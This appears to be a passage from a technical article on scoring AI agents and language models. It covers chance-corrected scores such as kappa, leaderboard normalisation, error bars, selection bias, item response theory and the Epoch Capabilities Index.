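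Another option is to average each agent's ranks across the tests. Correcting for chance never changes the order within a test, so it cannot change the average rank. *NeuralBench* (2026), which compares models that interpret brain recordings, rescales its scores against a dummy model but uses average ranks for its overall ranking. But ranks ignore the distances between models, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) points out. X and Y would tie because each has one first place, and they would still tie if X's lead were a single question.

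### The second Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known average of corrected scores was the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2024 and retired in March 2025, according to a post by burtenshaw, a member of its staff. It averaged six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula, which is kappa multiplied by 100, except that any score below chance becomes 0. Benchmarks made up of several subtasks had each subtask corrected separately before averaging. The resulting multipliers for five of the six were:

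| Benchmark | Chance baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0 | 1.00 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| MuSR (reasoning over long texts) | 0.50, 0.20 and 0.33 | 1.58 |

The figure for MuSR assumes an equal gain on its three subtasks. The sixth benchmark, BBH, combines 23 tasks.

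Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that the formula gives more weight to benchmarks "where models perform close to random (harder benchmarks)". But the multiplier depends on the baseline, not on how well models do, so MATH, one of the hardest benchmarks in the set, had the lowest multiplier.

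The correction changed which benchmarks looked hardest. In Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced the new version, MATH and MMLU-Pro had the lowest raw averages, but MATH and GPQA had the lowest corrected ones. Most models scored close to the 25% that guessing earns on GPQA. The correction also makes gaps between models look wider. On GPQA, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B had a corrected score of 4.92 and the base version 19.67, a gap of about 15 points. Those scores correspond to success rates of 28.7% and 39.8%, a gap of about 11 percentage points.

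The announcement uses invented scores to show that the ranking of models can change too. Model A gets 0% on a written test and 52% on a two-option test, while model B gets 10% and 40%. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25, but B leads 5 to 2 with the leaderboard's formula.

This reversal happens only because negative scores are turned into 0. Without that step, B's 40% becomes −20, its average is −5, and A stays ahead. Whether the adjustment is justified depends on the length of the test. On 100 two-option questions, 40% is two standard deviations below chance and could be bad luck, but on 1,000 questions it is more than six. If negative scores are kept, random guessing averages zero. Turning them into 0 raises that average, because lucky guessers keep their gains and unlucky ones lose nothing. On 100 two-option questions, a random guesser would average about 4 points out of 100.

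The leaderboard also used a baseline of 1/10 for all of MMLU-Pro. In the discussion *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that 17% of the questions have between three and nine options. The maintainers agreed and welcomed a fix, but later closed the discussion for inactivity. The error was small. Even if all of those questions had three options, the correct baseline would be 0.14, and a 60% success rate would give a corrected score of 0.54 instead of 0.56. One proposed fix could have done more harm. It would have grouped questions by number of options, corrected each group separately, and taken a plain average of the groups. Because there are eight possible numbers of options, the ten-option questions, which make up 83% of the test, might have counted for only an eighth of the score.

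### CORE and its later use

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project on choosing training data for language models, calls the same correction "centered accuracy". Its main measure, CORE, is the average centered accuracy over 22 tasks, and a longer version covers 53. Researchers still use CORE to track small models during development. According to *MoME* (2026), the version in nanochat, a popular program for training such models, reads each task's chance baseline from a file and takes an unweighted mean of the corrected scores.

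CORE is an unweighted average of corrected scores, so a gain in raw accuracy counts for more on tests where guessing succeeds more often. One extra percentage point on WinoGrande, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, raises CORE by 0.09 points on a scale of 100. The same gain on the written quiz questions in Jeopardy raises it by 0.045. CORE also includes the four-option benchmark HellaSwag twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without (*Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, 2026). A gain of one point on both versions adds 0.12, nearly three times the effect of the same gain on Jeopardy.

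People trying to train models cheaply use CORE to set a target score. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, the creator of nanochat, gave the CORE score of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as 0.256525 and said he could now beat it with about $73 of computing (quoted in Willison, 2026). CORE is far less precise than those six decimals suggest. *pretraining priors d26 base*, a model card from August 2026, reports that CORE varies by about 0.0165 from one training run to another. Its own model scored 0.2485, which is below GPT-2's score by only about half of that variation.

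### Other reference points

The same arithmetic works with end points other than chance and perfection. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, uses (raw − low) / (high − low), where "low" can be the score from random guessing and "high" is an upper bound. The multiplier is then 1/(high − low), so changing either end point changes the test's weight in the average.

In their own analysis, Longjohn and colleagues take "low" and "high" from the lowest and highest scores in repeated resamples of the test results. This puts the most weight on tests where the models did about equally well. If scores on one test run from 60% to 65%, each percentage point becomes 20 points on the new scale, even if the differences are mostly noise. Adding a much weaker model would stretch the range and change every model's score.

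*AgentHPOBench* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It tests agents that tune the settings of machine-learning experiments, scoring the starting result as 0 and a reference result from the task's code repository as 1. If the starting result is 0.90 and the reference is 0.91, an agent that lowers the result to 0.85 would score −5, which could outweigh several good results elsewhere. The benchmark therefore limits each score to between −1 and 1, so an agent that far exceeds the reference gets no more credit than one that matches it.

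Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also rescales each benchmark between a lower and an upper reference score, but does not limit the results to that range. Readers can compare two of its overall scores only if both use the same references. The same applies to any corrected average, so evaluators should publish the baselines with it.

### How often the ranking changes

The reversals in this section use invented scores. The available evidence from real scores suggests that a moderate change of weights usually leaves most of a ranking intact. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared several ways of combining scores on a set of image tasks. Its weighted averages and the geometric mean ranked the models almost the same as the plain average did, with rank correlations above 0.95. However, none of these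 weightings corrected for chance, and the top two models can swap places even when the correlation across the whole list is high. Larger changes of weight can matter more. On the same benchmark, Longjohn and colleagues found that a model with a poor overall rank could lead when certain tasks had more weight.

The correction reorders closely matched models more easily. In *What are the best systems?* (2022), multiplying one task's synthetic scores by 2 severely disturbed a ranking based on the mean. The correction applies the same factor to scores on a two-option test.

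Corrected scores can also change conclusions about a single model. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, models learned to recognise text written at different levels of numerical precision. After training, the success rate was about 60% when the model chose among three texts and 61% when it chose between two. These rates are nearly equal, but the kappas are 0.40 and 0.22.

### The error bar of a corrected score

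A success rate measured on a limited number of questions would have come out differently on another set. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions scored right or wrong as √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. Because the correction divides differences by 1 − c, it does the same to the standard error:

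standard error of kappa = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − c)

If an agent gets 70% of 200 questions right, the standard error of its success rate is 0.032. On a two-option test, its kappa is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.065, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 0.27 to 0.53. The correction makes the result look less precise, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the agent beats guessing, because the agent is 6.2 standard errors above chance on either scale.

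High baselines do cost precision, however, when the aim is to measure how much an agent knows. The table compares formats for an agent that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest:

| Format | Expected success rate | Standard error of kappa, 200 questions | Questions needed to match 200 written ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 40% | 0.035 | 200 |
| Ten options | 46% | 0.039 | 256 |
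| Four options | 55% | 0.047 | 367 |
| Two options | 70% | 0.065 | 700 |

The formula treats the baseline as exact, which is correct for 1/k. A baseline measured by running another system, such as a model that sees only the answer options, has a standard error of its own. If it comes from a separate set of questions, the approximate variance of kappa is

SE(p)² / (1 − c)² + (1 − p)² SE(c)² / (1 − c)⁴

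where SE(p) and SE(c) are the standard errors of the success rate and the baseline. For an agent with 70% right and a baseline of 40%, each measured on 200 questions, kappa is 0.50. Its standard error is 0.061, compared with 0.054 if the baseline were exact. The added uncertainty shrinks as the agent approaches 100%. When both systems answer the same questions, their errors are usually related, and the evaluator can allow for this by bootstrapping: drawing questions at random from the test, with replacement, and recomputing both scores each time.

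### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. Miller found that this can be badly wrong when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was three times the naive one after accounting for the grouping. On a mathematics test with the same problems in several languages, the standard error was almost twice the naive one. Agentic tasks that share a database or a codebase can be related in the same way. After calculating the larger standard error, the evaluator still divides it by 1 − c.

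Such mistakes appear to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

Running the agent several times on each question reduces the variance of its average score, but only partly. In one of Miller's examples, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with a single run, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four halve it. More runs can never remove over two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Treating five runs on each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent questions would therefore understate the error. The evaluator should average the runs for each question before calculating the error bar.

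Variation between training runs needs a separate check. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, Shen and Li (2026) compared ways of training small language models and separated the variation due to the random start of training, the choice of examples in the prompt, and the choice of test text. Two of their methods had average CORE scores of 10.4 and 10.2 out of 100 over three training runs. If their models vary as much between runs as the one on the August model card, this difference could easily be due to chance.

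### The error bar of an average

For tests that share no questions, the variance of a plain average of J corrected scores is the sum of their variances divided by J². If X and Y each answered 200 questions per test, their corrected averages have standard errors of 0.034 and 0.037. X leads by 0.017, with a standard error of 0.051 if the two agents' errors are independent. On the raw average, Y leads by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Neither lead is large enough to establish a ranking, and it would take about 7,200 questions per test to distinguish X's corrected lead from zero at the 95% level. The two-option test contributes about two-thirds of the variance in X's average and three-quarters in Y's, because the correction doubles the standard error of its scores along with any difference between agents.

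When tests share material, their errors can be positively correlated, which makes the real error of the average larger than the simple sum gives. For example, CORE's two versions of HellaSwag use the same questions, so an unusually easy selection would raise both scores. Longjohn and colleagues' general formula accounts for this by adding, for each pair of tests, twice their covariance multiplied by both weights.

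A small test can cause most of the uncertainty in an unweighted average. In a simulated comparison by Longjohn and colleagues, models A and B take tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. They tie on the two larger tests, but on the smallest B gets 115 right and A gets 100. Although B is the better model in the simulation, the 95% interval for the difference in averages includes zero, and nearly all of its width comes from the 200-question test.

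They also try a Bayesian model, which combines the results with prior expectations about A and B. Its interval excludes zero, but the prior already puts B at 52.5% and A at 50%, with the weight of about 4,000 questions. Such a prior can strongly influence the answer, so an evaluator without good grounds for one would do better to add questions to the small test.

### Comparing agents on the same questions

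Agents often find the same questions easy or hard, and comparing them question by question removes that shared variation. Suppose agent A gets 140 of 200 two-option questions right and agent B gets 124, with 30 questions that only A gets right and 14 that only B gets right. The difference in kappa is 0.16. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.094 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.35, so the agents could be equal. Using the question-by-question differences gives a standard error of 0.065 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.29, so A is ahead.

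When the baseline c is fixed, the correction multiplies a difference and its error by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether the difference is significant. To average several tests, the evaluator calculates the paired difference on each test, divides it by that test's 1 − c, and then combines the results. The *evalci* (2026) software calculates paired and grouped intervals for many models and benchmarks.

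Pairing matters most on small tests. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the error of a comparison at 1 to 2 points when the evaluator pairs the problems and averages repeated answers.

### Leaders and lucky guessers

Choosing the highest score from a list favours agents that were lucky on that set of questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling this excess to the full number of tasks, they concluded that the two leaders' score of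 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that, and 13 models at the top had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks. To check the adjustment, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

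SWE-bench tasks have a baseline near zero, so correcting for chance would hardly change the 0.9-point excess. On a two-option test, the correction would double it to 1.8 points of kappa.

Selection also happens when an evaluator tries many prompts on one agent and reports the best result. The usual baseline is too lenient here, because it describes a single random guesser. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, replace it with the expected score of the best of t random guessers:

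baseline = (1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

The sum runs over k, the number of right answers, from 0 to n, and F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k right. The term in brackets is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly k right. On 100 two-option questions, the baseline rises from 50% for one guesser to 57.5% for the best of ten. On 1,000 questions, the baseline reaches 57.5% only with more than 10,000 guessers.

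Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of six small language models, using 16 tasks from BIG-bench. Of the 288 best results, 255 beat the ordinary baseline. But 56 of those 255, more than a fifth, did not beat the stricter baseline, which is the score expected from the luckiest of many guessers.

The stricter baseline works better as a score to beat than as P(E) in the kappa formula. It depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried, and subtracting it would penalise an agent that knows most of the answers too much, because such an agent gains less from selection than a guesser does. A more direct check is to calculate the probability that the best of t guessers would do at least as well as the agent. One guesser gets 60 or more of 100 two-option questions right about 3% of the time, but the best of ten does so about 25% of the time. If there are enough questions, the evaluator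 can instead choose the prompt on one set and score the agent once on another, where the ordinary baseline applies.

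## Whether correcting for chance also corrects for difficulty

In PARADISE, Walker and colleagues justify comparing agents that do different tasks in two sentences. They first call kappa better than other measures of success because it removes the agreement expected by chance and so reflects "the inherent complexity of the task". They then conclude that kappa "provides a basis for comparisons across agents that are performing different tasks".

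They never define complexity apart from chance agreement. If complexity means only how rarely a guess succeeds, the first sentence is true by definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. Two tasks can have the same chance of a correct guess and still require very different levels of ability. Comparing agents across such tasks would work only if correcting for chance also corrected for difficulty.

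Carletta, from whom they took the statistic, had the more modest aim of measuring uniformly how reliably people apply a set of labels. Her measure should be low when labels are hard to apply, because the researcher wants to know that people are applying them inconsistently. But in a comparison of agents, a low figure could mean either a weak agent or a hard task.

### Where the claim works

P(E) falls when an attribute has more possible values and when the keys use them more evenly. In dialogues that amount to filling in a form, P(E) reflects part of the task's difficulty. A speech recogniser that has to distinguish 100 city names has more similar-sounding words to confuse than one that only has to distinguish "morning" from "evening". For the same success rate, kappa is higher when there are more possible values. An agent that gets 78% of values right has a kappa of 0.56 if there are two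 equally common values, 0.71 if there are four and 0.78 if there are 100.

Agent A in the train example fits this pattern. Its separate kappas are almost equal, even though its success rate is highest on the attribute with only two values. The figures are invented, so they illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it.

However, adding more values soon makes little difference to kappa. At a success rate of 78%, going from two values to four adds 0.15 to kappa, from four to 100 adds 0.07, and from 100 to 10,000 adds only 0.002. The recogniser's job may keep getting harder as names are added, but kappa can't exceed the success rate because P(E) can't fall below zero.

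Another example in the PARADISE paper shows that the number of values an attribute can take may be only loosely related to the work involved. In a 35-turn dialogue taken from Smith and Gordon, an agent talks a user through repairing an electronic circuit. Identifying the circuit takes two turns, and that attribute has many possible values. Checking that the repair worked takes 17 turns of flipping a switch, turning a knob and reading a display, but that attribute has only two values, yes and no. Judged by P(E), identifying the circuit is the more complex task, even though it takes far fewer turns.

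Walker and colleagues also extend the train task by having the agent find out whether the caller wants to reserve a seat or buy a ticket, which gives it one more thing to get right. If the two requests are equally common, the pooled baseline falls from 0.079 to 0.071, which suggests a more complex task, but the average of the separate baselines rises from 0.318 to 0.354, which suggests a simpler one.

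### Tasks with the same baseline

If each question has four options, primary-school sums and graduate physics problems both have a chance baseline of 0.25. An agent that gets 90% of the sums right therefore has the same kappa, 0.87, as an agent that gets 90% of the physics problems right, even though the physics problems are harder.

On open-ended tasks, P(E) is close to zero whether the work takes a minute or a week. Kappa is then almost equal to the success rate, so an agent that completes 60% of one-minute tasks scores about the same as one that completes 60% of week-long projects. Differences in difficulty are largest on open-ended tasks, where the correction has almost no effect.

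Difficulty can also vary within a single task. Walker and colleagues say in their introduction that background noise may affect performance. A caller on a noisy street is harder to understand than one in a quiet office, but the scenario, its key and P(E) are the same. Difficulty also varied in the Italian timetable trials, where both agents did much better with staff than with newcomers, although the baseline was near zero for both groups.

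Kappa depends only on the success rate and the chance baseline. Harder tasks lower the success rate, which lowers kappa unless the baseline also falls by just enough to compensate. There is no reason to expect that of a baseline calculated from the possible answers.

### What the correction removes from a test score

A standard formula in educational testing, the three-parameter model, has separate terms for guessing and difficulty. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that place test-takers and questions on the same scale:

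P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

- P is the probability that the agent gets the question right.
- "Ability" is the agent's position on the scale.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When ability equals b, P is halfway between c and 1.
- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how steeply P rises as ability passes b.
- c is the success rate of an agent with almost no ability, so it plays the part of the chance baseline.
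- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Subtracting c from both sides and dividing by 1 − c gives

(P − c) / (1 − c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The left side is the kappa formula with c as P(E). The right side no longer contains c but still contains b, so in this case the correction completely removes the effect of chance and leaves the effect of difficulty unchanged.

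The table applies the model to one agent, with an ability of 1, on four kinds of question with a set to 1:

| Options | c | Difficulty (b) | Raw success rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0 | 87% | 0.73 |
| Four | 0.25 | 0 | 80% | 0.73 |
| Four | 0.25 | 2 | 45% | 0.27 |
| Ten | 0.10 | 2 | 34% | 0.27 |

Correcting for chance gives the agent the same score in both formats, 0.73 on the easy questions and 0.27 on the hard ones. This improves on the raw rates, which differ between formats by seven points on the easy questions and 11 on the hard ones. But the agent's score still depends on the difficulty of the questions it was given.

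With two agents, the order can come out wrong. An agent with an ability of 2 scores 0.50 on the hard questions, while the weaker agent, with an ability of 1, scores 0.73 on the easy ones. Solving the equation for ability shows what is missing:

ability − b = ln(kappa / (1 − kappa)) / a

A kappa of 0.73 places the agent's ability one unit above the difficulty of the questions, but it doesn't determine where either lies on the scale. To compare agents that took different tests, an evaluator has to estimate the questions' difficulty, b, from other data.

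### The model's assumptions about guessing

The model gives every agent the same c on a given question. One interpretation is that an agent either solves the question or guesses, and that all agents guess equally well. This assumption fails when agents have partial knowledge or when some options mislead weak agents.

The correction also removes c completely only if the evaluator knows its value. Suppose the options contain clues that raise the true c to 0.35, but the evaluator uses 0.25. The corrected score rises from 0.73 to 0.77 on the easy four-option questions and from 0.27 to 0.37 on the hard ones. A wrong baseline distorts scores on hard questions more because the agent guesses on more of them, so it can make a hard test look easier than it is.

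A further assumption is that one number describes an agent's ability on every task. This is plausible for two arithmetic tests but doubtful for booking trains and repairing circuits, since one agent may be better at booking and another at repairing. All these assumptions favour the claim that kappa makes scores comparable across tasks of different difficulty. Yet even if guessing fits the kappa formula and agents rank in the same order on every task, the corrected score still depends on difficulty.

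### How kappa depends on answer frequencies

Kappa also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with how hard the questions are. Suppose an agent judges refund requests and is right 90% of the time, both when the correct answer is "yes" and when it is "no". Only the mix of requests changes:

| Correct answers, yes/no | Success rate | PARADISE's formula | Cohen's kappa | Bennett's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
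| 50/50 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90/10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 99/1 | 90% | −4.05 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The requests are no harder to read in one row than in another. An agent that knows 80% of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest would produce all three rows, and only S recovers the 80%. The −4.05 arises because PARADISE compares the agent with an imaginary guesser who says "yes" 99% of the time and is right on 98% of requests. The agent's accuracy is eight points lower, and the formula divides that shortfall by the two points between the guesser's accuracy and 100%.

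In a related weakness of Cohen's version, agents raise their own chance baseline when they say "yes" to most requests because they correctly see that most qualify. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa can't give credit for agreement that comes from expertise.

The effect is just as large with human raters. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses data in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 times on "yes" and once on "no", and their kappa was 0.18. Changing the split to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, with the same number of disagreements.

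In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, Foody calculates that when a computer maps satellite images and gets 95% of the labels right, Cohen's kappa can be anything from −0.026 to 0.900. The lowest value is reasonable, because that map misses every case of the rarer class. In a more troubling example, only 42 of 1,000 cases belong to the rare class. The map gets about 95% of each class right, yet its kappa is only about 0.6, which counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale.

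### The case against kappa as a measure of performance

Some critics want researchers to stop using kappa to compare classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. In one set of their examples, the classifier gets one "yes" item and one "no" item right and mislabels five "no" items, while the number of missed "yes" items grows. With five missed, it gets 2 of 12 items right and its kappa is −0.67. With 100 missed, it gets 2 of 107 right and its kappa is −0.10. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which with two categories is the ordinary correlation between the correct answers and the answers given. It falls from −0.67 to −0.82 in the same examples.

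Delgado and Tibau's conclusion is broader than their examples. Every reversal they present happens below chance, where few evaluators would care which classifier is ahead. Their examples also add items along with the extra errors, so the two results come from different tests, although they say the problem can arise with the same key.

On a fixed test, an agent at or above chance always gains kappa by correcting an error. To see this, rewrite Cohen's formula as

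1 − kappa = (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(E))

Suppose the agent changes one of its n answers from the wrong answer j to the right answer i. Its observed error rate falls by 1/n. The error rate expected by chance changes by (kⱼ − kᵢ)/n, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the shares of the two answers in the key. Since 1 − kappa is the observed error rate divided by the expected one, kappa rises whenever (1 − kappa)(kᵢ − kⱼ) is less than 1. This is always true if kappa is at least 0 and the key contains more than one answer.

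The reversals are therefore weak evidence against using kappa to rank competent agents on one test. They are stronger evidence against using it to compare results between tests, which is the use that Walker and colleagues proposed. Switching to the Matthews coefficient would not solve this problem, because it also depends on the mix of answers. For the agent that judges 90% of refund requests correctly, the coefficient falls from 0.80 on the balanced key to 0.62 and then 0.26 as the key becomes less balanced.

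Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, tests the kappas more directly, by mixing a known share of informed answers with guesses and checking which measure recovers that share. In one case 15% of the answers are informed. The correct answer is "yes" 80% of the time, but the agent guesses "yes" only 20% of the time:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of informed answers | 0.15 |
| Informedness | 0.15 |
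| Cohen's kappa | 0.08 |
| Scott's pi | −0.17 |
| PARADISE's formula | −0.81 |

The last row applies PARADISE's formula to the same mixture. When the agent guesses "yes" as often as "yes" is the correct answer, all the measures in the table give 0.15.

Powers recommends informedness, which for two possible answers is the success rate on items whose answer is "yes", plus the success rate on items whose answer is "no", minus 1. An agent that ignores the question scores 0 however often it says "yes". The refund agent's informedness is 0.80 on all three keys, so this measure removes the dependence on answer frequencies that makes kappa hard to compare. But it does not correct for difficulty. An agent that is right 90% of the time on plain requests has the same informedness as one that is right 90% of the time on requests a lawyer would find hard.

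Foody goes further and objects to any correction for chance, because a map label is right or wrong however the classifier arrived at it, and lucky labels help the map's user as much as any others. This is persuasive for a finished product, but evaluators mostly test agents to predict how they will do on new work, and an agent that gains from guessing among four options loses that gain when it has to write its own answer. If the real job offers the same choices in the same proportions as the test, Foody's argument applies to agents too, and the raw success rate is the better forecast.

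The best-known attack on kappa is "Death to Kappa", a 2011 article by the geographers Pontius and Millones. It recommends dropping kappa and dividing the errors into two parts. Quantity disagreement arises when the classifier uses some categories too often and others too seldom. Allocation disagreement is the rest, where the totals match but the labels are on the wrong items. Of agent A's 22 wrong departure cities, nine count as quantity disagreement and 13 as allocation disagreement. The split helps a developer, since the first part suggests a bias towards certain names and the second suggests confusion between calls. It does not put different tasks on a common scale, and "Death to Kappa" does not claim that it does.

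The campaign has had mixed success. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, checked 200 articles that cited "Death to Kappa". A quarter followed both recommendations, half followed one, and a quarter followed neither.

### The defence of kappa

People who use kappa for classifiers usually want it to depend on answer frequencies. *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning* describes looking for moments of sleep in recordings that are mostly wakefulness. The researchers chose kappa because they wanted a single number that would reveal when a program labels everything "awake". They accepted the drawback that kappa is zero for any recording with only one class. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* recommends kappa for the same reason when one outcome is rare.

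The refund agent illustrates the defenders' point. On the 99/1 mix, ten of 1,000 requests should be refused. The agent refuses nine of them, but it also refuses 99 customers who qualify, so only 8% of its refusals are correct, compared with 90% on the balanced mix. The fall in Cohen's kappa from 0.80 to 0.14 reflects a real loss of usefulness, while S and informedness do not change.

Epidemiologists have made a similar argument. When researchers record an exposure such as smoking with random errors, its link to a disease looks weaker than it is, and how much weaker depends partly on how common the exposure is. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* stresses that kappa depends strongly on how common a trait is, but concludes that in some circumstances kappa indicates how much such errors distort the result. In those circumstances, a version of kappa that didn't depend on how common the trait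 is would be less informative.

The defence works for a classifier or an agent that will face the same mix of cases as in the test. But it justifies kappa as a measure of how useful the answers are on that mix, which makes tasks harder to compare. Kappa can fall from 0.80 to 0.14 without any change in the agent or the individual requests, so it can't also measure ability that carries over from one task to another.

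When two tests have the same possible correct answers in different proportions, an evaluator can use each agent's success rate for each answer to calculate its expected score on a common mix. An agent that gets 95% of the "yes" requests and 75% of the "no" requests right scores 85% on a balanced test and would score 93% on a 90/10 mix. This calculation assumes that the agent's success rate on each kind of request doesn't change with the mix, which Foody warns may not hold. It also assumes that the requests in the two tests are equally hard to judge, which an evaluator can't confirm from kappa or the confusion matrix.

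## Measuring task difficulty directly

An evaluator can learn how hard a test is from other agents' results on it, from the time skilled people need for its tasks, or from ratings of what each task demands. Each source puts agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties on the same scale. But the sources define difficulty differently, so a task can be hard by one definition and easy by another.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

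Item response theory estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once from a table of scores, with a row for each agent and a column for each test or question. A program starts with arbitrary values, predicts each score from the gap between ability and difficulty, and adjusts the values until the predictions fit the table as well as possible. A test that only the strongest agents do well on gets a high difficulty, and an agent that does well on such tests gets a high ability.

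This works only if something connects the tests. Suppose agents P and Q took different tests and got the same corrected score, while agent R took both:

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | – |
| Q | – | 0.50 |
| R | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Without R's scores, we could not tell whether P or Q is more able, because adding ten units to both Q's ability and test 2's difficulty would leave Q's predicted score on test 2 at 0.50. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, R's scores imply that its ability is one unit above the difficulty of test 1 and one unit below that of test 2, so test 2 is two units harder. P's ability equals the difficulty of test 1 and Q's equals that of test 2, so Q is two units more able than P despite their identical scores. The model predicts that Q would score 0.88 on test 1.

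Shared questions can serve the same purpose as shared agents. If both tests contain the same 20 questions, P's and Q's results on those 20 show how much the two agents differ in ability. Sharing agents is usually easier, because an evaluator can run the same AI agent on both tests without it getting tired or remembering the first one.

The estimated difference in difficulty between two tests depends on which agents link them. If R had trained on material like test 2 and scored 0.50 there, test 2 would seem only one unit harder than test 1, and Q's lead over P would halve even though their answers stayed the same. Using many linking agents averages out their individual strengths, but it doesn't correct for a strength they all share.

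### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this method to published benchmark results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. They used each benchmark's overall score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula is

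score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

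Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still give the same model different scores, because their slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score, WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
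| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Even after correcting for chance and difficulty, 59% on WeirdML can therefore reflect the same ability as 72% on ARC-AGI.

The slope depends partly on how similar the questions are in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares two ways to write 1,000 questions. If the questions are roughly equal in difficulty, they distinguish well between models near that level and poorly between all others. If their difficulty varies widely, they cover more models, but there are few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

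Ability estimates are also less precise for agents that score near the top or bottom of a test. On a test of 200 equally difficult questions with a baseline of zero and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the estimated ability is 0.14 for an agent that gets 50% right, 0.32 at 95% and 0.71 at 99%. A nearly perfect score shows that the agent's ability is well above the test's level, but not precisely how far above.

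Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. For a model tested at several settings, the index uses the best score on each benchmark, which favours models that had more attempts. The highest score on the index as of November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

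### How stable the estimates are

The overall trend depends little on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped a random subset of benchmarks in each of 100 trials, the median rate of improvement among leading models was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 from the full set. In 95% of the trials, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference.

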